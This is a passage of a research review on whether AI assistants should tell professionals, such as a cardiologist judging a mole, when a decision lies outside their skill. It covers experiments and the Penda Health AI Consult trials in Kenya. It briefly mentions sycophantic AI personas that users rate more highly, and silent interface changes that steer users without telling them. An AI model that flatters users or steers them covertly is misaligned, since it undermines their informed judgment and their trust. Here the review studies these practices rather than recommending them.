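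Ma and colleagues checked the method on 30 people recruited online. The volunteers' rules correctly predicted 80.7% of their next 20 decisions. Volunteers with higher average estimates tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.48, so the estimates accounted for about 23% of the differences in accuracy between people. But this correlation only compares people's averages. To decide when to warn someone, a system needs to know which of her judgments are doubtful, and the correlation doesn't show whether the estimates can identify them.

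Another of their checks comes closer. The researchers looked at cases where either the volunteer or the AI was right, but not both. By comparing the two correctness likelihoods, Ma and colleagues identified the right party in 76.4% of these cases. A simpler rule, which trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%, managed 66.7%. So modelling the person did help, but the method still backed the wrong party about a quarter of the time. The volunteers' own confidence would have been no substitute, since in a small separate test it was unrelated to their accuracy. (The researchers went on to show such estimates to people, with results that belong to the next section.)

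It would be hard to do the same for moles, because a photograph cannot be reduced to five facts. The researchers also acknowledge that some people rely on intuition they cannot write down as rules. If Simon was right that intuition is recognition, this difficulty will be greatest with skilled professionals. The cardiologist would also have to judge twenty moles. If a clinic could persuade her to do that, it might as well use moles with known biopsy results and tell her how she did.

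### Whether experts add anything to an algorithm

Some researchers have tested whether the judgments of a whole group of experts contain information that an algorithm lacks. A doctor who makes more mistakes than the algorithm may still use information that the algorithm lacks, so comparing their accuracy cannot settle the question. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test and applies it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates these patients' risk from nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure.

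The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts and swaps the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs. If the doctors had no useful information beyond those facts, swaps should improve the decisions as often as they worsen them. If the doctors had noticed something else that mattered, most swaps that make a difference should be harmful. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse, 2 would have made them better, and the rest would have made no difference. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result. The doctors might have used information that the score leaves out, for example by asking whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

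Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would also have caught 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. So even if an assistant is more accurate than a doctor on average, the doctor's judgment isn't necessarily worthless.

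However, the test measures skill only indirectly, by whether a doctor adds anything to the machine. A cardiologist who read heart tracings superbly, but used exactly the features that the machine uses, would add nothing, and the test would find no expertise. Alur and colleagues also pooled all the doctors, so an assistant could not use their result to decide which doctors to warn, or about what.

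*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), by three of the same researchers, refines the test by grouping cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart, then checking within each group whether the experts' judgments correlate with the outcomes. A hospital could use this to identify the kinds of case in which its doctors add to the algorithm's predictions. This is close to the information a competence warning needs, but where the test finds no contribution from doctors, there may simply have been too few cases to detect one.

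Such tests need good records of outcomes. The emergency data largely avoided the selective labels problem because the researchers could see whether patients the doctors sent home returned within 30 days. But nobody follows up the moles that a cardiologist decides to leave alone, so there are no outcomes to test those decisions against.

### Errors that the person and the system share

Detecting that a judgment lies beyond a person's skill is of little use if the system makes mistakes on the same cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used an income-prediction task much like the one above. Showing people the AI's confidence helped them trust it at the right times, but did not by itself make the joint decisions more accurate. They suggest that the outcome may depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the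 AI lacks to make up for its errors. Conversely, a doctor who relies on an AI assistant needs it to be right when she is wrong.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before a hospital adopts a language model, it should have clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately and count the cases that both get wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% of 7.5%), about half the 1.5% in the example.

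Because the model's errors overlap with the clinician's, its average accuracy overstates how much it can help. In this example, the model is wrong in 7% of the cases that the clinician gets right, but in 16% of those that the clinician gets wrong. Measuring the overlap also takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would meet their suggested standard of proof only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases would meet it 60% of the time.

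Results suggest that the overlap between people's errors and AI systems' errors varies from task to task. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 simulated consultations. All five systems gave the wrong main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case was wrong too. The physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their errors had been unrelated to the systems' errors, we would expect them all to be wrong in at most three or four of the eight cases. But the systems were right about many cases that the physicians missed. The best system, made by the company that ran the study, got 82% right, compared with the physicians' 57%.

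In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), specially trained models and a panel of experts judged 89 proposals for management research. Both were right on 24 proposals, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If their errors had been independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 19, so their errors overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

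An assistant's judgments can also overlap with a clinician's because it copies them. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which researchers examined 58 cases. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first. An assistant that reads "benign mole" in the clinician's note before it looks at the photograph may therefore be less useful as a check. A developer could give the photograph to a separate copy of the model that has not seen the note.

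The cardiologist may then give too much weight to the assistant's agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a system's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. The modelled people count the shared evidence twice, and where the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, they decide worse with the advice than without it. If the cardiologist and the assistant both rely on the mole's even colour, the assistant's agreement should hardly raise her confidence, and it is not evidence that she is judging within her skill.

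### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 of a professional's judgments, 5% of which are outside her skill. It flags 80% of those judgments (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The detector therefore flags 40 of the 50 judgments outside her skill, but also 95 of the 950 within it. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

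| Judgments outside skill | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 99% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% | 77% |

Cutting the false alarms by nine-tenths would improve the result far more than catching every judgment outside a person's skill, which would barely change it. The same detector does much better where such judgments are common, as they might be when a doctor covers for a colleague in another specialty.

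Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the flags achieve. Let $p$ be the probability that a flag is warranted, $B$ the benefit of a warranted flag and $C$ the cost of a false one, both compared with staying silent. On average, a flag gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)C$, so it is worth raising when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a correct warning does as much good as a false one does harm, the system should speak only when the warning is more likely than not to be correct. If the benefit is five times the harm, one chance in six is enough. At a 30% chance, the benefit has to be at least 2.4 times the harm. An assistant could therefore reasonably warn about a possible melanoma on weak evidence and keep quiet about a billing code on strong evidence. False warnings take time to read, and a professional who sees many of them may stop reading warnings.

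The benefit is easy to overestimate, because a judgment outside someone's skill is often right. In the first section's example, the cardiologist was right about 95% of heart rhythms and 70% of moles. At those rates, 28 of the 40 warranted flags would fall on judgments that were right anyway, and 12 on mistakes. About 5 of the 95 false flags would also fall on mistakes. So only about 17 of the 135 flags, or one in eight, would fall on a mistake. $B$ therefore has to be an average over all the warranted flags, including those that send a patient with a harmless mole to a dermatologist.

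$B$ also depends on whose judgment replaces hers. It is large if she refers the patient to a dermatologist. If she adopts the assistant's opinion, the benefit depends on how reliable the assistant is with moles, especially those she misjudges, and could be negative. A system that cannot estimate its own accuracy on a task may still have good reason to recommend a referral, but not to offer its own answer in place of hers.

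A warning also has to be able to change what the cardiologist does. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make a similar point about consulting a human expert, whose opinion has no value for a decision if the best action is the same whatever the expert says. They combined an AI's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists and looked at the cases where the two disagreed most. When they weighted a missed disease and a false alarm equally, the radiologist's opinion had no value for the decision in 11% of these cases. When they gave a false alarm five times the weight of a missed disease, that rose to 97%, with the same radiologists and X-rays. Similarly, if the cardiologist has already decided to refer her patient, a competence warning won't help her and may annoy her.

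An ordinary chat assistant can estimate very little of this, because it has only the current conversation and perhaps some notes from earlier ones. The biopsy result arrives weeks later in another system, and usually nobody tells the assistant. It therefore cannot calculate the cardiologist's correctness likelihood or find out whether it makes the same mistakes as she does. But it has her job title, the subject and the published research on who judges moles well, which is enough to make $p$ high in her case. For a family doctor it may have only the average for the profession, and a warning based on that would also go to the doctors who are good at recognising melanoma.

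The cardiologist's own assistant is part of her clinic's records system, so it could gradually do better by saving her opinion of each mole before giving its own and comparing both with the biopsy results. It would still have no way to check her judgment of the moles she told patients not to worry about, unless the clinic arranged for a dermatologist to look at a sample of them.

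## Ways to word the warning, and what happened when people were told

An assistant with good grounds to warn the cardiologist about the mole still has to decide what to say. The argument's third premise is that telling professionals about the limits of their skill improves their decisions, but whether it does may depend on the wording. The assistant has at least six options.

| Form | What the cardiologist would see | What the assistant has to know |
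|---|---|---|
| Reason about the case | "The border looks uneven and there are two shades of brown." | How to read this photograph |
| Anyone's reliability | "Even experienced dermatologists miss nearly one melanoma in four." | Published accuracy figures |
| Her experience | "Cardiologists rarely find out whether they were right about a mole." | Her specialty and training |
| Probability | "Estimated chance that you are right: 70%. Estimated chance that this system is right: 80%." | Her record, or a model of how she judges |
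| Specialist | "A dermatologist could look at this photograph before you sign the note." | Who judges moles better |
| Silent change | No message. The software shows its own reading before asking for hers, or holds it back until she has given hers. | Which of them is likelier to be right |

The wording that gives a reason about the mole is a case warning, and the one that mentions her experience is a competence warning. The remark about dermatologists conveys that the task is hard without singling her out, but she might conclude that she may as well judge the mole herself. Suggesting a specialist gives her something to do but no reason to do it. A silent change leaves her nothing to argue with, and a later section discusses whether that makes it manipulative.

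The probability could be the most misleading wording for moles, even though it looks the most precise. Since most moles are harmless, her probability of being right would be high even if she could not recognise a melanoma, and it would reassure her about a judgment she ought to doubt. The assistant would do better to show how many melanomas doctors like her catch.

Research on feedback gives some reason to make the warning about the mole rather than the doctor. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effects of feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. They proposed that feedback works less well the more it shifts attention from the task to the self. *Relational Wellness in Brief Medical and Dental Feedback* applies this idea to doctors and dentists.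 It recommends specific remarks about what someone did, with a clear next step, and suggests that warmer wording is probably not enough.

By this theory, the remark about the uneven border and the suggestion to see a dermatologist should both work better than the remark about cardiologists. But the theory is about feedback on finished work, whereas the cardiologist would be warned before making a decision. Three experiments come closer to that situation.

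### Showing people their chance of being right

In the main experiment of their 2023 paper, Ma and colleagues used the estimates of people's correctness likelihoods, described in the last section, to test the probability display and two silent changes. They recruited 289 US graduates online. As before, each participant made 20 income predictions unaided, which the software used to model how that person judged incomes. Participants then made 20 more predictions, and the AI was right about 14 of these. The researchers assigned participants to five groups.

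| What people saw in the second 20 cases | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both likelihoods | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, before or after their own | 76.7% |
| The AI's answer, only when the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

People in the third group saw a sentence telling them whether they or the AI probably had the better chance of being right, above two gauges showing the estimates. In the fourth group, if the software rated the person above the AI, it asked for the person's own prediction first. Otherwise, it showed the AI's answer immediately. The fifth group always saw an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but the software hid the AI's answer whenever it rated the person higher.

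Each of the three uses of the estimates added less than one correct answer in 20, compared with people working alone. When each was compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the p-values were 0.078 for the display, 0.027 for the changed order and 0.078 for the hidden answers. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the changed order meets that standard. The display, the closest of the three to a competence warning, has weaker support.

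Showing the AI's confidence did not help by itself, and a more recent experiment had a similar result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that an AI's help raised people's accuracy on visual reasoning puzzles from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding probabilities, heatmaps or explanations to the AI's answer made no reliable difference.

Most of the benefit in the 2023 experiment came from cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw both likelihoods agreed with the AI somewhat less often than people who saw only its confidence (p = 0.07). The two silent methods had clearer effects. Where the AI was right, none of the three methods made a reliable difference. One participant wrote that when her own figure was higher than the AI's, "it confirmed my opinion". The display may therefore have helped mainly by showing people when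 to trust themselves.

A competence warning has the opposite purpose, and there was little sign in the experiment that the display achieved it. There was also little room for improvement, because people working alone already answered correctly in about 80% of the cases that the AI got right.

Ma and colleagues asked the 59 people who saw the likelihoods what they thought of them. Fourteen (23%) doubted the estimate of their ability, and one called it "just a guess". Fifteen (25%) ignored the figures, while 19 (32%) sided with whichever was higher. Only five (8%) mentioned losing confidence because their own figure was low. Six looked at the figures only when they felt unsure, and one of them said, "I would not consider it when I felt I was totally correct." If the cardiologist treated a warning that way, she would ignore it when she was confident but wrong, which is when she would need it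 most.

People accepted the estimate of their ability more readily when the software used it to change the order than when it displayed the figures. But the silent methods had drawbacks. People who often could not see the AI's answer did worse than the confidence-only group when the AI was unsure but right, perhaps because they had got used to doing without it. The changed order relies on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. In the clinic, an assistant that rated itself above the cardiologist would show her "possible melanoma" before she had formed a view, and she would anchor on it whether or not it was right. Even for incomes, the estimates had rated the wrong party higher about a quarter of the time.

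### Correcting people's confidence beforehand

In 2024, Ma and colleagues tried to bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy, so that people could decide for themselves when to trust the AI. This is less personal than a verdict on each case. The task was again to predict incomes. In a first experiment with 94 people, larger calibration errors correlated with both under-reliance on the AI (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34).

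The researchers then compared three exercises with no exercise, among 241 people working without AI:

- **Think the opposite.** Before stating their confidence, people named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Bet.** People could stake up to ten coins on each prediction. They started with 200 coins, worth a dollar in total.
- **Feedback.** People first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, the software gave the right answer and told them whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. It then summed up their record, for example by telling them that they tended to be overconfident.

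All three exercises made people more accurate. Thinking of the opposite and feedback also reduced the calibration error, but betting did not. People found thinking of the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other exercises. Those who did no exercise had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the thinking and feedback groups did. That fits the first premise, that people with badly calibrated confidence may not notice anything is wrong.

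For the last experiment, the researchers chose the feedback exercise. They gave it to 57 people and gave another 60 no exercise. Both groups then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The feedback group showed less under-reliance, but over-reliance did not reliably change.

This result does not establish that people who knew their own limits made better use of the AI, because the researchers measured under-reliance by how often people's final answers were wrong when the AI was right. Someone who gets better at predicting incomes will improve on that measure even if she ignores the AI. The feedback group averaged 78% accuracy before seeing any advice, which was already higher than the other group, and the AI's advice did not reliably improve on that. In the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the two groups' accuracy did not reliably differ.

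Practice could plausibly explain much of the benefit, because the feedback group had worked through 20 cases with answers, while the other group had seen only demonstration cases. Betting had also made people more accurate without correcting their confidence, which suggests that some exercises help simply by making people think harder. If a clinic gave the cardiologist 20 mole cases with known biopsy results, she might learn as much about moles as about her own skill at judging them. The exercise would then be training rather than a warning, though what she learned about moles would be a good reason to do it.

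When people in the feedback group disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, they made more mistakes than people who had received no feedback. A confident but mistaken assistant could similarly mislead a cardiologist more easily once she has learned to doubt her judgment of moles.

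Asking people to think about their confidence may do little. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it barely changed how well they relied on the AI. Questions from the AI worked better, making people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its incorrect ones. So the assistant might do more good by asking the cardiologist what makes the mole look benign than by asking how sure she is.

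### A tutorial that exposed people's mistakes

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tried to show people that they were worse at a task than they thought. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions in two batches of six, with four more questions in between. For each question, people chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

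For about half the participants, the four middle questions served as a tutorial. After each one, the software gave the correct answer and, if the person had chosen wrongly, explained what was wrong with that choice. The other participants answered the same questions without learning the answers.

In the first batch, people who overrated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores correctly. This comparison is partly circular as evidence that overconfident people reject good advice, because rejecting good advice lowered people's scores, which made them more likely to count as having overrated themselves.

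After the tutorial, people judged their scores more accurately. Among the 87 tutored people who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

| First self-assessment | People | Accuracy before the tutorial | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |

If the tutorial caused these changes, it seriously harmed people who had underrated themselves and did little for those who had overrated themselves, the people it was meant for. Their small gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.075). He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made people who had underrated themselves too confident, or put them off the AI by exposing its mistakes, since the AI got two of the four tutorial questions wrong.

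But either of those effects should have made people stick to their own answers more, and they did not. The people who had underrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements after the tutorial, compared with 47% before it. When their own first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer 30% of the time, down from 72% before the tutorial.

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. He and colleagues sorted people by comparing their estimated and actual scores on just six questions. Someone who got lucky would score higher than she had estimated and be classed as underrating herself. Her luck would probably not last, so her score would tend to fall in the second batch even if nothing happened in between. People who had been unlucky would tend to improve.

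Suppose everyone has a 57% chance of getting each question right and estimates a score of three out of six. Those who happen to get four or more right will count as having underrated themselves, and their average score will be 74%. In the next batch they will average 57%. Luck alone would produce a fall almost as large as the one in the experiment.

The participants in this experiment may not have differed much in their skill at logic. Over both batches, they averaged 56.9%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If they had all been equally skilled and the questions equally hard, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 14. The gap between the two groups shrank from 27 points to 4, but with so much luck in the scores, we would expect most of it to close without a tutorial.

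*Skill and self-knowledge* calls this problem double-dipping, because researchers use the same score to sort people by skill and to measure how badly they misjudge themselves. Researchers can avoid this error by sorting people with a separate set of questions. The problem also affects research on the Dunning–Kruger effect, which He and colleagues set out to study. This effect is the claim that people with little ability at a task overestimate their ability. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that statistics can explain the effect without any psychological bias.

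The same doubt applies to the improvement in self-assessment. The analysis included only people who had misjudged their first score, and some of them would have been closer the second time anyway.

If accuracy fell just as far among people who had underrated themselves but did not get the tutorial, then the tutorial did no harm to those who did. He et al. do not report that comparison. Across all participants, they found no reliable difference in second-batch accuracy between people who got the tutorial and people who did not (p = 0.122). They think that harm to one group may have cancelled out the benefit to the other, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either.

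The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that exposing people's mistakes helps them use an AI, and only weak evidence that it hurts them. Developers still have reason to check separately how it affects people who already doubt themselves, because an average over all users could hide a loss in that group.

All three sets of experiments tested members of the public in sessions of about half an hour or less. The tasks were income predictions and logic puzzles, and nobody's career or patient depended on the results. None of the researchers told a trained professional that her training did not cover the task. Ma and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for experts or in high-stakes work.

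Professionals may be harder to persuade. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people who felt more capable were less willing to defer to advice. In one such study, professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

### When a language model comments on the user

The assistants in these experiments were simple statistical models or fixed answers. A language model can discuss a user's skill in ordinary words, but by then it may already have changed how sure the user feels.

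Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones restored only some of the caution. The accuracy figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, where AI advice is often right. The drop in "I don't know" answers matters more here, because a competence warning is meant to prompt that response.

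Other research is consistent with this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after they stopped using it. In one of the studies in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), the confidence of people who asked a generative AI for advice was less closely linked to their accuracy.

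The cardiologist might admit, if asked, that she is unsure about the mole. Once the assistant has given a fluent opinion, she may no longer feel unsure, even if the opinion is wrong. The assistant may therefore need to point out the limits of her skill before it gives its own reading of the photograph, though none of these experiments tested that order.

In two other experiments, a language model did comment on how people were doing. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 UK adults practise fractions and then take a test without help. While practising, most of them could ask a language-model assistant for hints or complete answers. After each question, some of these people also received a short message from a language model. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice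 about their own understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help.

| Group | Practice questions on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI and a reward for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI, messages and reward | 10% | 64% |

The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The reward, which gave fewer points to people who had asked for more help, had no reliable effect on either outcome. So people can respond well when software comments on how they are working. This experiment is also stronger evidence than the tutorial, because Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and compared the groups directly.

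But the messages were about something people had just done and could do differently on the next question. The cardiologist can't gain a dermatologist's skill between one mole and the next. A message modelled on these might tell her that she recorded the mole as benign without using a dermatoscope or getting a second opinion, and let her decide whether that was enough. It would focus on the task, as Kluger and DeNisi's theory recommends.

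People may rate an assistant lower for being frank. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared AI personas that flattered users to different degrees. On a five-point scale for respect, users gave the objective persona an average of 3.66 and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They still exchanged about as many messages with the objective persona as with the others. The objective persona did not warn users about their competence, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how users would react to a warning.

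In the other experiment, reported in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), more than 90 novice counsellors practised on simulated clients, and some also received feedback from a language model. Strong expressions of empathy became less common among those who only practised, but not among those who also received feedback. The difference between the groups was fairly large (0.72 standard deviations). The feedback made no reliable difference to how capable the counsellors felt, and their ability to judge their own skill remained mixed.

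The feedback improved what the counsellors did without changing their opinion of themselves. If that also holds for practising doctors, an assistant could get the cardiologist to send the photograph to a dermatologist without persuading her that she is a poor judge of moles. It might do so by commenting on the mole's border or offering to arrange the referral, without mentioning her skill. A competence warning would then be most useful when the assistant cannot interpret the photograph, or when she needs a reason to refer the next patient too.

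## How practising professionals respond when a machine corrects them

Doctors have patients and a professional reputation to protect, unlike the volunteers who predicted incomes and solved logic puzzles. Several trials have recorded how doctors respond when software flags a problem, and the largest took place in Kenya.

### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is the tool that prompted a clinical officer to check a feverish infant's heart. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic records. Most of Penda's patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years' training and a supervised internship. They treat problems from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior doctor to ask.

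The tool runs in the background. When an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and clicks elsewhere, the tool sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and shows as a tick. Yellow shows as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still leave the record unchanged. All the alerts are warnings about the case, and the tool does not estimate the officer's skill.

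*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer in every 14.

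The true benefit may be smaller. These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the result. Two reviewers assessing the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. The reviewers also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so their record-keeping may have improved more than their care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

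In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 of their patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and that two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

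The notes improved again. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failure did not reliably change, occurring in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

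An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted figure points the opposite way from the raw percentages. The likeliest reason is that the two groups' patients attended different clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and the clinic at Zimmerman supplied 1,088 of the patients in the tool group but only 401 of the others. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whoever provides it, a group with more patients there will look worse. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

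| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics but looks harmful overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis comes closer to comparing patients within each clinic. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. However, the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the clinics may be less alike than they look.

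The adjusted result is about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. The range makes a benefit that large unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. Some habits hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it.

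The officers without the tool may also have learned from it already. Penda had offered all its staff an earlier version in 2024, and half the clinicians in the 2025 study used the newer one. The trial began four days after that study ended. By the end of the study, the share of visits that set off a red alert at the first check had fallen from 45% to 35% for clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for their colleagues. The clinicians with the tool had learned either to avoid common mistakes or just to write notes in a way that set off fewer alerts. If some of them then joined the trial's comparison group and kept those habits, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

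### Advice half followed

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Refusals can account for at most 232 of the 716 choices that the panel called unjustified. In at least 484 cases, the officer acted on some or all of the advice, and in at least 289 of those the officer followed it only in part. An officer might, for example, order the test that the alert suggested but also keep the antibiotic that it questioned. Some officers may have had good reasons that were never recorded, such as a patient who could not pay for a second test. Newer models would presumably write better alerts than GPT-4o, but 92% of these alerts were already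 sound, and most of the benefit was lost after the alerts were given.

Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the 2024 version of the tool, yet they made little use of the advice they requested. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations, and in 62% of them the clinician changed nothing in the notes. The researchers also calculated that clinicians acted on 22% of the helpful advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

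If clinicians tended to leave their notes unchanged, that could explain much of both the low adoption rate for good advice and the high rate for bad advice. The review counted harmful advice as adopted if it matched the final notes. When the researchers re-examined the advice they had classed as most harmful, they found that the model had usually left something out, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the tool completely would therefore count as adopting that advice, but as rejecting a helpful correction. The re-examination covered only 37 of the 115 harmful responses.

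### Neglect or backlash

Professionals who disregard a correct warning may not have seen it, read it or found time to act on it. Or being corrected may have provoked a backlash, making them perform worse or trust the tool less. Developers can often fix such neglect with better software. A backlash would be a stronger argument against competence warnings, which are more personal than other warnings.

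There is plenty of evidence that professionals neglect machine corrections. One cause is alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings when there are too many of them. Penda's developers ran into it during testing, when their tool flagged gaps in patients' medical histories so often that they had to make it more lenient. Because of a software fault, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check, trapping clinicians in a cycle of pop-ups. Doctors elsewhere have similar complaints. In *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, 13 studies mentioned obstacles such as excessive clicks, pop-ups and screens that would not advance until the user had dealt with an alert.

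Warnings can also come too late. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left the room for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. The cardiologist has the same problem, because she told the man his mole was harmless before she told the assistant. To act on a warning of either kind, she has to contradict herself in front of him or call him back.

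Penda's experience suggests that employers can considerably reduce the neglect of alerts. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who had the tool and in a comparison group for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, asked respected colleagues to coach the others, and publicly recognised clinicians who used it well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. It is unclear which of these measures worked. In the early weeks, some alerts were not reliably visible. An infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

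Penda also told clinicians their own rate of unresolved alerts and which decile this put them in among their colleagues. The ranking surprised many of them. This is the closest these studies come to telling professionals about their own ability, but the rate measured how clinicians responded to alerts, not how accurate they were, and it did not show which kinds of case they handled badly.

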